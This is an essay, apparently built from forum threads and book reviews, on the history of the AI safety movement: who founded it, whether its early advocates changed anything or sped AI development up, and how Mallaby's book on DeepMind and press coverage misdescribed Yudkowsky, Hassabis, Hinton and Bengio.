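Ngo wasn't surprised that outsiders had done it. He said older researchers have absorbed the existing way of thinking and have much more to lose. The participant replied that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation, and posted a chatbot's summary of who the founders were. The summary doesn't support the point very well, because it describes Alan Turing as a young mathematician when he published his founding paper and Ralph Merkle as a student when he helped to invent modern cryptography. Somebody else added that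 Gregory Chaitin had been quite young when he co-invented algorithmic information theory. The participant also made a better distinction, that those fields were narrow and mathematical when they began. Unlike a young researcher in such a field, Yudkowsky had no proof that could convince an old professor.

Ngo's remark about having more to lose connects this puzzle to Krueger's testimony. If scientists with reputations stayed away because the subject could damage them, people without reputations were left to start the field. Skeptics then cited their lack of standing as a reason to ignore them. The risk to careers may have done most of its harm this way, by deterring people whose careers therefore never suffered.

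### Credit for what

Matthews credited the early advocates with being right that AI would matter enormously, but several readers asked whether those advocates had changed anything. One longtime skeptic among them thought that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence, and that recent progress in AI might have led the Pope and the United Nations to speak up anyway. The skeptic also suspected that companies would have studied how their models work without being urged to, because customers don't want a black box.

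Another former skeptic answered that admitting the movement had been right about AI's trajectory was a huge concession, whatever effect the movement had. Others pointed to the government institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes that effective altruists had helped to create or staff, but nobody could show what would have happened without them. Being right and making a difference deserve separate credit, and the second is harder to check.

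People who claim influence over AI may also have to accept blame for speeding up its development. Transformer's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind helped launch the race that Yudkowsky had spent years warning against. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else."

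There is a similar dispute about OpenAI. In a thread Kiely started in *WilliamKiely's Shortform* about a new history of DeepMind, one user remarked that it was as if the AI safety community had created OpenAI. Another said the community really had created it, because Bostrom's book and an early safety conference in Puerto Rico had led directly to Musk organising it. A third user disagreed at first, but then agreed after recalling that Max Tegmark's 2017 book had presented OpenAI's founding as good news. This user still thought that competitors to DeepMind would have appeared eventually, perhaps after somebody pitched the billionaires a different story.

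The early advocates gave Musk his reason for thinking AI so important, though they didn't control him, and at least one prominent member of their circle applauded what he did as a result. Anyone who says that Hinton and Bengio should share the blame for the danger has to admit that some of the people who first warned about it should too.

### Disputed retellings

Long-time safety researchers' clearest complaint about misdescription is about the story that AI executives invented the risk to make their products sound powerful, which has little to do with Hinton and Bengio. Krueger answers that AI safety existed before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The co-founder of AI Impacts gives a year-by-year history, from running an online reading group on *Superintelligence* when it was new, through the first Future of Life Institute conference in 2015, to the survey of 2016. These dates show that the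 executives didn't invent the idea, but not what an executive hopes to gain by repeating it now.

*The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, blurs a disagreement between Hassabis and Yudkowsky. In a passage on the spring of 2023 that Kiely quoted, Mallaby calls Yudkowsky an "extreme doomster" and describes his refusal to sign the March letter as a roundabout endorsement of Hassabis's argument against a pause. Both men thought a short pause would achieve little, but they agreed on almost nothing else. Hassabis refused to sign because he thought a pause could make things worse, since chips would keep improving and many more people could join the race once it ended. Yudkowsky refused because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether.

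Mallaby also writes that Yudkowsky thought any measures could be justified. Yudkowsky's proposal is extreme, but narrower than that. He describes a government ban on frontier AI development that willing countries would enforce on others by airstrike if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Kiely next quotes a paragraph in which Bengio, Hinton and Hassabis sign the extinction statement with the heads of the other labs, and the safety debate "inched forward". The paragraph mentions neither the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, nor Krueger, who says he initiated it. A reader could easily conclude that the early advocates were extremists and that famous scientists then supplied a sensible version of their argument. Hassabis's explanation for signing gives a similar impression. He told Mallaby that anyone who cited LeCun against having a safety debate would now hear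 that Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei thought it worth having.

An early advocate could reasonably resent this, but nobody in Kiely's thread objected to the passage or to the word "doomster". The only correction there concerned Hassabis. Kiely had linked to a magazine article that quoted part of a chapter about him, decided it left out important context, and replaced it with the full chapter.

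A favourable LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* didn't complain about the book's portrayal of Yudkowsky either. The review does point out that Mallaby wrote "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he meant Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Matuschak makes the opposite mistake in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, attributing the March letter to the Future of Humanity Institute. The mistakes are trivial, but they suggest that even sympathetic writers have trouble telling the older organisations apart.

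Journalists have also misdescribed the pioneers. Bengio opened his August 2023 essay by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that he had never said this. He had told the BBC that it was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something good for humanity.
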